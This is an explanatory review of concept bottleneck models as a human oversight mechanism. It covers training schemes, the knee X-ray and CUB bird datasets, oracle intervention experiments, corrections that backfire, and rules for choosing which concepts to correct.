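# What concept intervention experiments show about concept bottlenecks as a human oversight mechanism

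## How a concept bottleneck works and what human oversight would require of it

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that reaches its answer in two steps. It first predicts a list of attributes that people have names for, called concepts, such as "bone spur" or "red wing", and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Because the input affects the answer only through the concepts, a person who spots a wrong concept can correct its value and have the model recompute the answer.

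Researchers used this design in 2009, before it had its current name, to build a face recogniser and an animal classifier, but neural networks that go straight from pixels to answer soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* with a simple way to turn an ordinary network into a CBM. They also tested what happens when someone corrects the concepts, and found that accuracy rose a good deal. Much of the later interest in CBMs rests on that result. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, call such models a promising framework for meaningful human oversight, though their paper is mostly about corrections that backfire. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, point out that the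 field assumes concepts will help people rely on a model to the right degree, and that evidence for this is still very limited. Whether correcting a concept gives a person control over the model depends a good deal on how the model works inside.

### From X-ray to grade

Suppose a hospital wants software to grade osteoarthritis of the knee. The input, x, is an X-ray. The first part of the concept bottleneck model (CBM), the concept encoder g, turns the X-ray into ten concept scores, one for each concept, such as how large the bone spurs are on a certain part of the thighbone or how far the space inside the joint has narrowed. The second part, the label predictor f, uses these scores to predict a severity grade between 0 and 3. In symbols, ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ), where the hats mark predictions and plain c and y stand for the true values. In Koh and colleagues' version, g is a standard 18-layer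 image network already trained on a large general collection of images, and f is a small three-layer network.

Nearly all of the computation happens in g, which is as opaque as any other image network, so nobody can easily follow how it turns pixels into a score for bone spurs. The design adds a checkpoint between g and f, where a radiologist can read ten scores labeled with terms she already uses at work.

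The concept layer works as a checkpoint only because the label predictor gets no information about the image except through the concepts. Some networks predict concepts alongside the answer, and overwriting "bone spur" in them does nothing because the answer never depended on that score. Others give the label predictor both the concepts and the image. A correction then has some effect, but the predictor may still detect the bone spur from the pixels. Researchers call this second path a side channel, and Koh and colleagues warn that it prevents anyone from cleanly changing a single concept.

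### One intervention, step by step

An intervention means overwriting one or more concept scores and running f again. In an invented example, a knee has a true grade of 1. The encoder returns 2.0 for bone spurs on the inner side of the thighbone, 0.9 for narrowing on the inner side of the joint, and values close to zero for the other eight concepts. From these ten scores, f computes a grade of 1.8. A radiologist looks at the film, sees that the supposed spur is an imaging artefact, and changes the 2.0 to 0. With the other nine scores unchanged, f now returns 1.1.

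The encoder does not run again after a correction, so if the same artefact also raised the score for spurs on the shinbone, that score stays wrong until somebody corrects it too. The correction also applies to only one X-ray. The weights of g have not changed, so a similar artefact in a later X-ray will probably produce a similar mistake. Nor does the correction change f, the rule that turns findings into a grade. If f gives bone spurs too much weight, the radiologist can only get the right grade by entering a finding she knows to be false.

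A correction is an intervention that sets a concept to its true value. Verghese and colleagues write S for the set of corrected concepts, so the edited list holds the true value cᵢ for every concept i in S and the predicted value ĉᵢ for every other concept. The correction is full if S contains all the concepts and partial otherwise. A radiologist can also intervene with a value she knows to be false to see how the grade responds. For example, she might set the joint space to normal and check whether the model still returns a severe grade.

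Correcting a concept score changes the model's prediction but doesn't show what would happen in a patient's knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. Reducing the swelling would then leave the arthritis unchanged, but correcting the model's score for swelling could still make the predicted grade more accurate.

### Three ways of training the two parts

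Training a CBM requires examples that each contain an input x, its true concept values c and the true answer y. It uses two penalties, a concept loss and a task loss. The concept loss measures how far the encoder's scores are from the true concept values, summed over the concepts, and the task loss measures how far the model's answer is from the true one. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining these losses, and several later results depend on which one a study used. Each entry below is a sum over all training examples.

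| Scheme | What training minimises for g | What training minimises for f |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | ConceptLoss(g(x), c) | TaskLoss(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | ConceptLoss(g(x), c), after which g stays fixed | TaskLoss(f(g(x)), y) |
| Joint | TaskLoss(f(g(x)), y) + λ × ConceptLoss(g(x), c) | the same sum, at the same time |

In the independent scheme, f is trained on true concept values and receives the encoder's imperfect scores only when the model is in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) notes that this mismatch between training and use tends to lower accuracy. The mismatch is an advantage for an overseer, however, because each correction replaces an imperfect score with the kind of input f was trained on.

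Under sequential training, by contrast, f learns from the scores that g actually produces, including its errors. Suppose g usually returns 1.6 for spurs whose true grade is 2. Then f learns to treat 1.6 as a grade-2 spur, and a radiologist who enters the correct 2 may push the answer too far, because f learned on a slightly different scale.

In joint training, the task loss also shapes the encoder. If shifting the "bone spur" score away from actual bone spurs makes the final grade more accurate, training will shift it until the increase in concept loss, multiplied by a weight λ (lambda), outweighs the reduction in task loss. As λ approaches zero, the scores no longer have to match the concept names, and the model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer in the middle. As λ grows very large, the result approaches that of the sequential scheme. Koh and colleagues searched for the value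 that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, and settled on 1 for the knees and 0.01 for a second task, identifying birds. These two values can't be compared directly, because the knee model uses squared error and the bird model uses a loss for yes/no predictions, which have different units. How closely a jointly trained model's scores follow their concept names still depends on λ, so a reader needs to know its value as well as the training scheme.

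### The knees and the birds

Much of the evidence comes from two datasets. One consists of knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a study that followed people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations (each of one knee at one visit) from 4,172 patients, with no patient in both the training and test sets. The model predicts the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which radiologists assign by eye on a severity scale from 0 to 4. *The effect of interactions between BMI and sustained depressive symptoms*, another study of OAI patients, describes grade 2 as definite bone spurs with possible narrowing of the joint space, and grade 4 as large spurs, marked narrowing, severe sclerosis (hardening of the bone) and deformed bone ends.

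The ten concepts are those same findings, listed by location. Eight are bone spurs and sclerosis, each on the thighbone and shinbone at the inner and outer sides of the knee. The other two are narrowing of the joint space on each side. The concepts are graded, so a score expresses how much of a finding is present. *Arthroscopic partial meniscectomy for a degenerative meniscus tear* describes a standard atlas for reading such films, which grades spurs and narrowing on a four-step scale from 0 to 3.

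This task suits a CBM about as well as any could, since radiologists use the concepts directly when they assign the grade. However, the concept values treated as true are not fully reliable. A single reader assessed every concept except narrowing. The OAI also recorded most of the findings only for participants who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some point, so Koh and colleagues followed earlier work in entering zero for everyone else. Because this left most knees of grades 0 and 1 with identical concepts, the team merged the two grades, giving a scale from 0 to 3. They also dropped eight other concepts, including bone cysts, because at least 95% of the training X-rays showed no sign of them.

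The other dataset is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), with 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and the model has to name the species in each. Each photograph comes with 312 yes/no attributes, which the dataset's technical report, *CUB 200 2011*, sorts into 28 groups such as belly colour. Crowdworkers without training in birds labelled the attributes, and they disagreed about, for instance, whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings. They then kept the attributes that at least ten species share, which left 112. Later work usually uses this set, though Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts to tell two sparrow species apart.

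The vote removes noise, but it also makes the "true" concept values in CUB facts about the species. A correction may therefore be wrong for the bird in the picture, which could be a juvenile or a female with different plumage. Someone who corrects all 112 concepts has more or less told the model the bird's species. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their bird results are optimistic because they assume that all birds of a species share the same concept values and that experts never misjudge them.

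Bird interventions differ from knee interventions in two practical ways. First, Koh and colleagues correct a whole group of concepts at once, reasoning that a person who looks at a wing reports its colour and does not answer a separate question about each possible colour. Second, they had to choose what number to enter for a correction. For a yes/no concept, the encoder produces a logit, an unbounded score that a formula can convert into a probability, and in their sequential and joint bird models f takes the logit itself. Because "yes" has no obvious value on that scale, they used the 95th percentile of the concept's logits in the training data for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no". The designers' choice of percentiles therefore determines how strongly the model responds when an overseer marks the wing as red.

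Because both datasets contain the true concept values, researchers can run interventions without people. A program replaces the predicted value with the true one. This program, called an oracle, simulates an overseer who never makes a mistake about a concept.

### What an overseer needs

Oversight requires more than a control that a person can operate. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective at reducing risk only if she meets four conditions. She must have causal power over the system or its effects, know enough about the situation to use that power well, be in control of her own actions (which exhaustion or a very dull job can prevent), and want to do the job properly. They also warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work. A concept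 score would also be a pseudo-option if a radiologist could edit it without any useful effect on the grade.

One public standard for human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while these are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). Most diagnostic imaging software counts as high-risk, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The provider must enable the overseer to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. These duties start to apply on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such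 as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects a postponement adopted in 2026.

A CBM adds little to the power to override, since a radiologist can already overrule any grading software by writing down a different grade. Any gain comes from being able to correct a finding and let the model redo the rest, which is most useful where people can judge the concepts better than the answer. For example, someone who cannot tell a Savannah sparrow from a Le Conte's sparrow can still see whether the bird's chest has stripes. The case for CBMs therefore depends more on the duties to understand, to interpret and to notice problems than on the power to override. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person who rubber-stamps automated outputs provides no meaningful oversight, even if every decision goes through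 them.

Article 14 and the four conditions let us break the claim that CBMs give people control into five questions that experiments can address.

Overwriting a concept score always changes the input to f, but even a true correction may not improve the answer. Verghese and colleagues hold that interventions should have predictable and beneficial effects if they are to support oversight. For example, a radiologist who correctly changes the bone spur score should not get a less accurate grade as a result.

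Human oversight requires that a few corrections be enough, because some concept models have hundreds of concepts and Verghese and colleagues expect overseers to check only a handful. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes the feasibility of an intervention from the overseer's capacity to act. Feasibility includes how often people must step in and how much effort it takes. A model that becomes reliable only after someone has checked all 112 attributes of a bird saves its overseer little work.

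To interpret the output correctly, a person needs each score to mean what its label says and the named concepts to cover what decides the answer. But a score may carry information about the answer beyond the concept it names, which researchers call leakage. The list of concepts may also be incomplete. For example, a radiologist who notices a bone cyst has nowhere to enter it in the ten-concept knee model.

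All this would also need to hold on unfamiliar inputs. People are supposed to catch anomalies and unexpected behaviour, which are most likely when inputs differ from the training data, such as films from a different X-ray machine. Corrections that work on ordinary test images might fail in the very cases a hospital keeps a human in the loop to catch.

Automation bias bears directly on whether people can provide this oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes the law as requiring providers only to enable awareness of the bias, not to make sure that anyone resists it. A list of concept scores could plausibly make an error easier to spot, or it could make a wrong grade look well founded. Experiments with an oracle cannot show which effect occurs, because a radiologist has to suspect a score before she can correct it, while the oracle reads the right value from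 the dataset.

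## What the accuracy-recovery experiments measured

In most experiments on correcting a CBM, an oracle corrects one concept, then two, and so on, while researchers measure task accuracy at each step. An intervention curve plots that accuracy against the number of concepts corrected, and a model's intervenability is how far the curve rises. Koh and colleagues produced the curves behind much of the later optimism, but their results were more mixed than the main finding suggests.

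### Ten findings on a knee

The knee model predicts the grade as a number, so Koh and colleagues measured its error as root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and true grades. On the scale from 0 to 3, their three CBMs started with an RMSE between 0.418 and 0.435. An ordinary network had an RMSE of 0.441, so predicting the grade through ten concepts did not increase the error here.

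They used a separate validation set to choose the order of corrections, correcting each of the ten concepts on its own and ranking them by how much each correction improved the predicted grade. The oracle then followed this order for every test X-ray. After two corrections, RMSE had fallen from above 0.4 to about 0.3, so the average squared error fell by roughly half. Checking two findings per film is not much work for a radiologist, and this is probably the best single result in favour of CBMs as an oversight tool.

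Independent training gave slightly less accurate grades than the other training methods when the oracle corrected no concepts, but the most accurate grades when it corrected all ten. This is expected if f works best on the kind of input it was trained on. A hospital that chose a model by its ordinary test error would therefore pick one whose grades improve less when radiologists correct its concepts.

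Koh and colleagues then looked for ways to make corrections fail. They trained a joint knee model with λ at 0.01 instead of their usual 1, which gave the concept loss very little weight. Entering true concept values slightly increased this model's error. Its ten scores still had clinical names, but they matched the clinical findings less well, and f had learned to predict from those scores rather than from true values.

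The researchers also replaced the small three-layer f with a single linear layer, which computes a weighted sum of the concept scores. Without corrections, the models were about as accurate on grades and concepts as they had been with the three-layer f, but corrections now helped less, and the researchers could not explain why. For the independent model, a mismatch between predicted and true concept values can't be the reason, because f learned from true values in both versions. Two CBMs can therefore have similar scores on both of the usual accuracy measures and still respond quite differently to an overseer's corrections.

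The oracle's values for the knees came mostly from a single reader. Koh and colleagues took this as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but they said that showing this would require more careful human studies, which they did not run. The zeros that stand in for unrecorded findings in people who never reached grade 2 are another problem. When the oracle corrects a falsely predicted bone spur in such a knee, it enters a zero that was inferred from the grade, which is what the model is supposed to predict. Koh and colleagues did not plot these knees separately, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from them.

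### Birds, by groups of concepts

Before any corrections, the bird CBMs were less accurate than an ordinary network. The ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of the test birds, compared with 19.9% for the joint CBM, 24.0% for the independent one and 24.3% for the sequential one. The first corrections to a CBM therefore only recover the accuracy lost by using it instead of an ordinary network.

The oracle corrected the bird concepts one group at a time, in random order. Koh and colleagues had no ranking to follow because they had retrained the final bird models on the validation images as well. Many of the corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird, and accuracy did not rise much until several groups had been corrected. The independent model again gained the most. The joint model, which was the most accurate CBM before correction, did not improve. Koh and colleagues partly blamed the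 percentile values that stand in for "yes" and "no", so they trained another joint model in which f takes probabilities as input. Corrections worked better on that model, but its error rate before any corrections was 22.4%.

They also tried to stop the oracle from reporting concepts that weren't visible in a photograph, using CUB's records of which bird parts can be seen in each one. According to the paper's main text, the oracle leaves a concept unchanged if its part is hidden. But according to the appendix, it sets the concept to 0, which would mark a bird with a hidden tail as having none of the listed tail patterns. Even with this precaution, they described the bird results as "still optimistic".

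### What the bird labels give away

The optimism comes mainly from the majority vote, which gave each species its own fixed list of concept values. The oracle takes its answers from these lists, so every correction reveals information about the bird's species.

Suppose that each answer about a group of concepts rules out three quarters of the remaining species. Then 200 species shrink to 50, to about 12, to about 3, and a fourth answer leaves only one. Real answers overlap and divide the species less evenly, so more of them are needed, but each one still reduces the number of possible species. In the independent model, f learned from this table. Once the oracle has filled in every concept, the encoder's predictions from the photograph no longer affect the result, so the right-hand end of the curve measures only how well f has learned which list of concepts belongs to which species.

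A person looking at a photograph would label some concepts differently from the species-level labels. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared those labels with what the original annotators recorded for each image and found that they agreed on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Including only annotations made with high certainty raised agreement to just 84%. Some of the disagreement is annotator error, but some arises because the part is out of view or because voting on one label per species erased differences in plumage between individual birds.

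Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the per-image annotations alone, and the best of them named the right species 37.5% of the time. That is far below the 70% or more that CBMs commonly reach on CUB, and even further below what an oracle with the species table can achieve. The 37.5% figure isn't a strict ceiling, since each image had only one annotator and yes/no labels drop graded evidence that a photograph contains. Saralajew and colleagues did not run any interventions.

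One small experiment did test corrections with per-image labels. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, trained a CBM on 25 of the species, using all 312 attributes as annotators had recorded them for each photograph. Accuracy was 39.6% without corrections, 43.6% with at most one, 42.5% with up to ten and 70.6% with every concept corrected. Corrections therefore raised accuracy even without the species-level vote, but up to ten of them added about three points. These results come from a single training run, and the exact figures could easily shift in another.

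The labelling matters because much of the evidence depends on CUB. Skirzyński and colleagues counted 123 papers on CBMs since 2020, of which 72 used CUB and six used the knee X-rays. The oracle test is also still standard. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, reports accuracy above 90% on a version of CUB with an incomplete concept list, after an oracle has corrected every listed concept.

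### Repaired answers and broken answers

An intervention curve shows only net accuracy. If e is the share of answers that were wrong before the edit, r the share of those that it repairs, and b the share of the right answers that it breaks, then

change in accuracy = e × r − (1 − e) × b.

The same rise in accuracy can come from edits that correct a few wrong predictions without changing any right ones, or from edits that correct many but make nearly as many right ones wrong. An overseer would want to know which, because in the second case she regularly makes right predictions wrong by entering correct concept values.

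*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in reporting both shares. Its model builds on CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and has one concept layer for the image and another for each class name. To score a class, the model multiplies the two scores for each concept and adds the five largest products. A language model wrote the concepts by listing typical features, surroundings and broader categories for each class. The combined list has 370 concepts for CUB and 4,751 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An object detector then labeled which concepts appear in each image.

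The main edit adds a fixed amount to the score of every concept that the detector found, whether or not the score was too low, rather than setting any concept to its true value. This raised accuracy from 81.74% to 87.06% on ImageNet and from 76.46% to 83.16% on CUB.

CUB has 5,794 test images, of which the model initially misclassified about 1,364. The edit corrected 60.67% of these, or about 828, but it also changed 9.92% of the roughly 4,430 right answers to wrong ones, or about 440. The net gain was about 388 images, with roughly one new error for every two corrections. The results were better on ImageNet, where the edit corrected around 3,750 of 50,000 images and introduced about 1,090 errors.

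Shi and colleagues tried five edits in all. The offset in this table is the 90th percentile of the model's positive concept scores, and the figures are for CUB.

| Edit to the image's concept scores | Accuracy | Errors repaired | Right answers broken | Net change in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.46% | – | – | – |
| Add half the offset to each detected concept | 83.16% | 60.67% | 9.92% | +388 |
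| Add the full offset | 77.22% | 61.12% | 17.82% | +44 |
| Add twice the offset | 71.74% | 59.43% | 24.46% | −273 |
| Replace all scores with the yes/no labels | 58.64% | 54.44% | 40.07% | −1,032 |
| Keep the scores of detected concepts, set the rest to zero | 52.50% | 12.03% | 35.04% | −1,387 |

As the offset grows, the share of errors repaired stays close to 60%, while the share of correct answers broken more than doubles. The success of the headline edit therefore depends on a small offset, and Shi and colleagues compared the settings on the test images themselves. Replacing all the scores with the labels is the closest of the five edits to a full correction in Koh and colleagues' sense, and it lowered accuracy by almost 18 points. On ImageNet, the same replacement lowered accuracy to 49.4%. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the lost strength of each score, to inputs unlike the training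 data, and to a detector that misses concepts and so marks them as absent. These are reasonable explanations, but a person marking which concepts she sees would face much the same problems.

A control experiment repeated the gentle edit with shuffled labels to check that the meaning of the concepts mattered. Each image kept its number of boosted concepts, and each concept was boosted about as often overall, but the labels no longer matched the scores they changed. Accuracy on CUB fell to 53.54%, almost 30 points below the result with unshuffled labels, which shows that boosting just any handful of scores doesn't help. On ImageNet, the shuffled edit did little damage, leaving accuracy at 81.08%.

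The control does not rule out another explanation, because the shuffle also destroys information about the class. The detector looked only for concepts listed for the image's true class. A photograph of a goldfish could get a label for "orange fins", but never one for a concept listed only for other classes. Boosting the labelled concepts therefore favours the right class, much as the species table does on CUB.

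Another result in the paper suggests how large this effect may be. On ImageNet, Shi and colleagues took the ordinary model and deleted every concept that the detector had not been set to look for, without adding any information about what the image shows. Accuracy rose from 81.91% to 86.46%, nearly as high as with the edit. They present this as a diagnostic, not a usable procedure, because it requires knowing the class. In a second model, trained to treat those concepts as unknown instead of absent, the same deletion lowered accuracy from 81.44% to 80.86%. So the hint seems to work largely because of how the first model was trained, but they ran the interventions on that kind of model.

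### When the editor already knows the answer

The hint about the class is visible in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), by Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues. Their system has no fixed list of concepts. A vision-language model describes the image in several captions, a filter removes class names from them, and a text classifier predicts the class from the words that remain. After training, they find the phrases that matter most to the classifier by deleting phrases from the captions and ranking them for each class by how far the correct class's score drops.

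In the "human intervention" experiment, a program inserts the top-ranked phrase of the true class into the caption and runs the classifier again. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8% on a set of flower photographs, from 62.3% to 75.2% on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) and from 41.7% to 55.5% on CUB. These figures cover only the 20 classes in each dataset that the classifier got wrong most often. Across all of CUB, the system's accuracy is 76.92%.

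Nobody could use this edit as a correction, because picking the phrase requires knowing the right class, and someone who knows that can just write down the answer. The phrase is also the one to which the classifier responds most strongly for that class, and the procedure does not check whether the feature is visible in the photograph. The experiment does show that the classifier reacts to changes in the caption, which is a precondition for correcting it. Given how strong the hint is, a gain of 12 to 14 points seems modest. Cagliyan and colleagues do not report the natural comparison, which would be to insert the top phrase of a wrong class and count how many right answers it overturns.

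### Better than before, or better than the alternative

A curve that rises from a low start may never reach the accuracy of an ordinary network. Skirzyński and colleagues separate these two comparisons with two measures. Let c̃ be the list of concepts after the edits, and let f₀ be an ordinary network that goes straight from the input to the answer. With P for the probability of a right answer on a new input,

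ΔAccuracy = P(f(c̃) = y) − P(f(ĉ) = y)

Gain = P(f(c̃) = y) − P(f₀(x) = y).

ΔAccuracy is the rise in an intervention curve. Gain is closer to what a hospital would need to know because it compares the corrected CBM with the model the hospital could have bought instead.

They measured both on pictures of cartoon robots, which come in two types, Glorps and Drents. The researchers wrote the rule that determines a robot's type from its body parts, with a little randomness. They therefore know the true concepts for certain, which is almost never possible with real data. Knees count in the rule, but the pictures are so small that the model can only guess whether a robot has them. An ordinary network classified about 88% of the robots correctly.

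The table gives the standard CBM's accuracy under several conditions. The program edits a robot only when a correction seems likely to change the answer. In the fourth and fifth rows, the list contains the concepts an annotator would have written down after seeing a limited sample of robots. In the last row, CLIP labelled the training images with those concepts.

| Concept list | Who corrects | No correction | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
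|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule's concepts | Oracle | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| The rule's concepts | Simulated expert, right 80% of the time | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| The rule's concepts | Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| From a sample | Oracle | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| From a sample | Simulated expert | 77.6% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 80.5% |
| From a sample, labelled by CLIP | Oracle | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |

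With the right concepts and an oracle, the CBM ends about four points more accurate than the ordinary network. With the concept list from a sample, ΔAccuracy is about eight points and the curve looks just as good, but Gain is about −2 points even after the oracle has corrected everything. The sample contained only six of the ten kinds of feet, so the list cannot describe the feet of 40% of the test robots.

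The simulated expert's results are more worrying for the claim of human control. An expert who is right four times out of five brings the CBM roughly level with the ordinary network after one correction, but every further round makes the CBM worse, presumably because the expert starts to overwrite scores that the model had right. An oracle's corrections can't cause a decline in this way, because an oracle never replaces a right value with a wrong one.

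A corrector's average accuracy also doesn't determine how much improvement its corrections recover. The expert and the language model were both right about 80% of the time, but the language model did no better than chance on knees, the concept that needed correction most often. Across the two lists written without a language model or CLIP, the expert recovered 42% of the oracle's improvement and the language model only 11%. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped only the two sets of answers on knees, the results nearly swapped too.

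One experiment also measured the work involved, using pictures of completed Sudoku boards. The model classifies a board as valid or invalid when it is confident enough to be right 99% of the time. Otherwise, a person checks some of 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. Work saved is the share of boards the model classifies minus the average share of concepts the person checks. On sharp images, the standard CBM saved 79.8% of the work without any help and 81.9% when the person checked up to three concepts on each doubtful board. With no limit on checking, the model classified more boards, but the work saved fell to 74.5%, though that figure varied a lot between runs. An accuracy curve would have kept rising because it doesn't count the work of checking concepts.

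### Reading a rising curve

Some of the gain shown by a curve reflects how poor the model was before any corrections. *TRACE* (2026), a CBM that assesses from brain scans how a tumour is responding to treatment, shows this across five splits of its data. Performance was measured by macro-F1, the average across classes of a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On the two splits where the model started at 0.359 and 0.388, an oracle's corrections added 14 and 26 points. On a split where it started at 0.696, corrections stopped helping after the second.

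The robot dataset shows the same effect by design. When Skirzyński and colleagues stopped the label predictor from using knees, the CBM became more accurate without interventions, and correcting every concept added only one or two points of accuracy, down from about eight. Much of the original rise had come from the oracle supplying information the model could not get from the image. A human overseer could produce most of that rise only if she could see details missing from the model's image, as a radiologist might with a sharper one.

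An intervention can change accuracy through the value someone enters or simply by replacing the model's score. Skirzyński and colleagues separated these effects by having the program "correct" each selected concept to the model's own answer, rounded to yes or no. With the rule's concepts, this changed nothing in the standard CBM, while true values raised accuracy on the edited robots by 25.4 points, so the whole improvement came from the information in those values. With the labels from CLIP, the model's own rounded answers lowered accuracy by 11.3 points and true values lowered it by 14.7. Most of the loss therefore came from replacing the score, which implies that the score encoded something besides the concept.

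Real data show a similar split. On skin-lesion images, correcting up to five of seven concepts raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8% for a model trained on clinicians' labels. For a model trained on labels from CLIP, the same number of corrections lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 60.2%. Many newer CBMs rely on automatic labels because expert labels are expensive, so the encouraging improvements in the knee data may not carry over to them.

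A rising curve shows that, on inputs like those in the test set, entering the dataset's own concept values without error moves the label predictor towards the right answer more often than away from it. A CBM can fail even this test, as the knee model with λ at 0.01 did. Because the curve is an average over many inputs, a radiologist cannot infer from it whether correcting a score for the film in front of her will help. It also gives little indication of which scores she would choose to change. In Bogani and colleagues' study, participants were far less likely to intervene when the model had the concept right, whereas the oracle in Koh and colleagues' knee experiment went through the concepts in the same order for every film.

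## Which concepts to correct, and how many

Few overseers will check all 112 attributes of a bird, so the first few corrections on an intervention curve matter more to them than the result after every concept is corrected. How much those first corrections help depends on which concepts are chosen. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* that a single wrong concept on CUB raised the task error by 25%, so finding the one wrong score can help more than confirming dozens of right ones. Some recent work still chooses concepts at random, including *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), which corrects random groups of concepts and averages five runs.

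### Rules for choosing a concept

A selection rule gives each concept a score, and the overseer corrects the highest-scoring concept first. Shin and colleagues compared six rules, with random selection as the baseline. The uncertainty rule picks the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. The influence rule multiplies each predicted value by how strongly the answer responds to a small change in it. The expected-change rule sets each concept to "yes" and then "no", measures how far the answer's probabilities would move in each case, and weights the two results by the encoder's probabilities. A fifth rule works the same way but scores concepts by the expected fall in uncertainty about the answer. The last rule picks the concept whose predicted value is furthest from the truth. It is a useful benchmark, but an overseer can't use it because it requires the correct values in advance.

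Skirzyński and colleagues used a version of the expected-change rule that is easy to work out by hand. For a yes/no answer, the score of concept k is

qₖ(1 − qₖ) × |h(qₖ ← 1) − h(qₖ ← 0)| / costₖ,

where qₖ is the concept's predicted probability and h is the probability of a "yes" answer with concept k set to the value shown. The first part is largest when the encoder is undecided, the second when the concept matters to the answer, and the division favours concepts that are quick to check.

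Suppose a model has to tell species A from species B and computes the probability of A as 0.1 + 0.5 × striped chest + 0.2 × yellow eyebrow + 0.1 × short tail. These numbers are invented. Each of the three concepts takes the same effort to check.

| Concept | Predicted probability | Distance from 0.5 | Influence (probability × weight) | Expected-change score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
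| Striped chest | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.024 | No |
| Yellow eyebrow | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.120 | 0.048 | Yes |
| Short tail | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.050 | 0.025 | Yes |

The uncertainty rule ranks the tail first, the influence rule ranks the chest first, and the expected-change rule ranks the eyebrow first. If the eyebrow took three times as long to check, its expected-change score would fall to 0.016, and that rule would also rank the tail first.

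The bird is a B, but the model gives A a probability of 0.745 because the encoder assigns a high probability to stripes that aren't there. Correcting the chest lowers the probability of A to 0.27 and changes the prediction to B. An overseer who follows either of the other two rules checks the eyebrow and the tail first, so if she has time for only two checks, she never corrects the mistake. Her two corrections are accurate, but they raise the probability of A to 0.875, a small example of the harm that partial corrections can do.

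The influence rule finds the error here, but it can also miss errors. It multiplies by the predicted value, so a bone spur that the encoder has missed, with a score near zero, goes to the bottom of the list however much it matters to the grade.

### From 43 corrections to 12

In Shin and colleagues' experiments on CUB, an oracle had to correct 43 of the 112 concepts to halve the share of misclassified birds when the concepts were chosen at random, but only 12 when the most uncertain ones were corrected first. After 20 corrections, random selection had lowered the error by less than 4 percentage points, while starting with the most uncertain concepts had lowered it by more than 16.

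Choosing by uncertainty instead of at random saves less work when the overseer corrects whole groups of concepts. Halving the error required correcting 11 of the 28 groups when they were chosen at random and 7 when chosen by uncertainty. Sharing a budget of checks across a batch of images, so that difficult images got more checks, also helped. This could work for a hospital that reads a day's films together, but not for a clinic that needs each result immediately.

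No rule did best in every case. On SkinCon, a set of 3,230 skin-disease images with expert concept labels, the expected-change rule did best, though its lead over random selection was smaller than on CUB. The rule that selects concepts for the largest fall in uncertainty did worse than random selection on bird models with sequential or joint training. On SkinCon, correcting concepts in models trained in either of these ways increased the error under every rule. A rule therefore needs testing on the particular model and data before anyone relies on it.

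Shin and colleagues also counted the cost of choosing. The time for one case is

T = τ_g + m × τ_f + n × τ_i,

where τ_g and τ_f are the times to run the encoder and the label predictor once, m is the number of runs of the label predictor, n is the number of corrections and τ_i is the time a person needs for each. Random selection and the uncertainty rule need one run of the label predictor. The expected-change rule needs 2k + 2 for k concepts, or 226 on CUB.

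On Shin and colleagues' hardware, the encoder took about 18.7 milliseconds and the label predictor about 0.03 per run, so all the computing for the expected-change rule takes about 25 milliseconds. A person took roughly 0.7 seconds to label one concept, so going from 43 corrections to 12 saves them about 22 seconds per photograph. Random selection becomes competitive only where running the model takes longer than asking a person, which Shin and colleagues regard as hypothetical. They also noticed that the expected-change rule tends to start with concepts that take people longer to label, which a simple count of corrections doesn't show.

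### What the savings owe to the labels

The same study found two problems with the values that oracles enter. One is entering zero for a concept when its body part is out of view. Shin and colleagues tested this on bird photographs for which the encoder had every concept right, so corrections should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its starting level. An overseer needs a way to leave a concept alone when she can't see it, because an interface that treats "can't tell" as "no" would introduce errors when she is being cautious.

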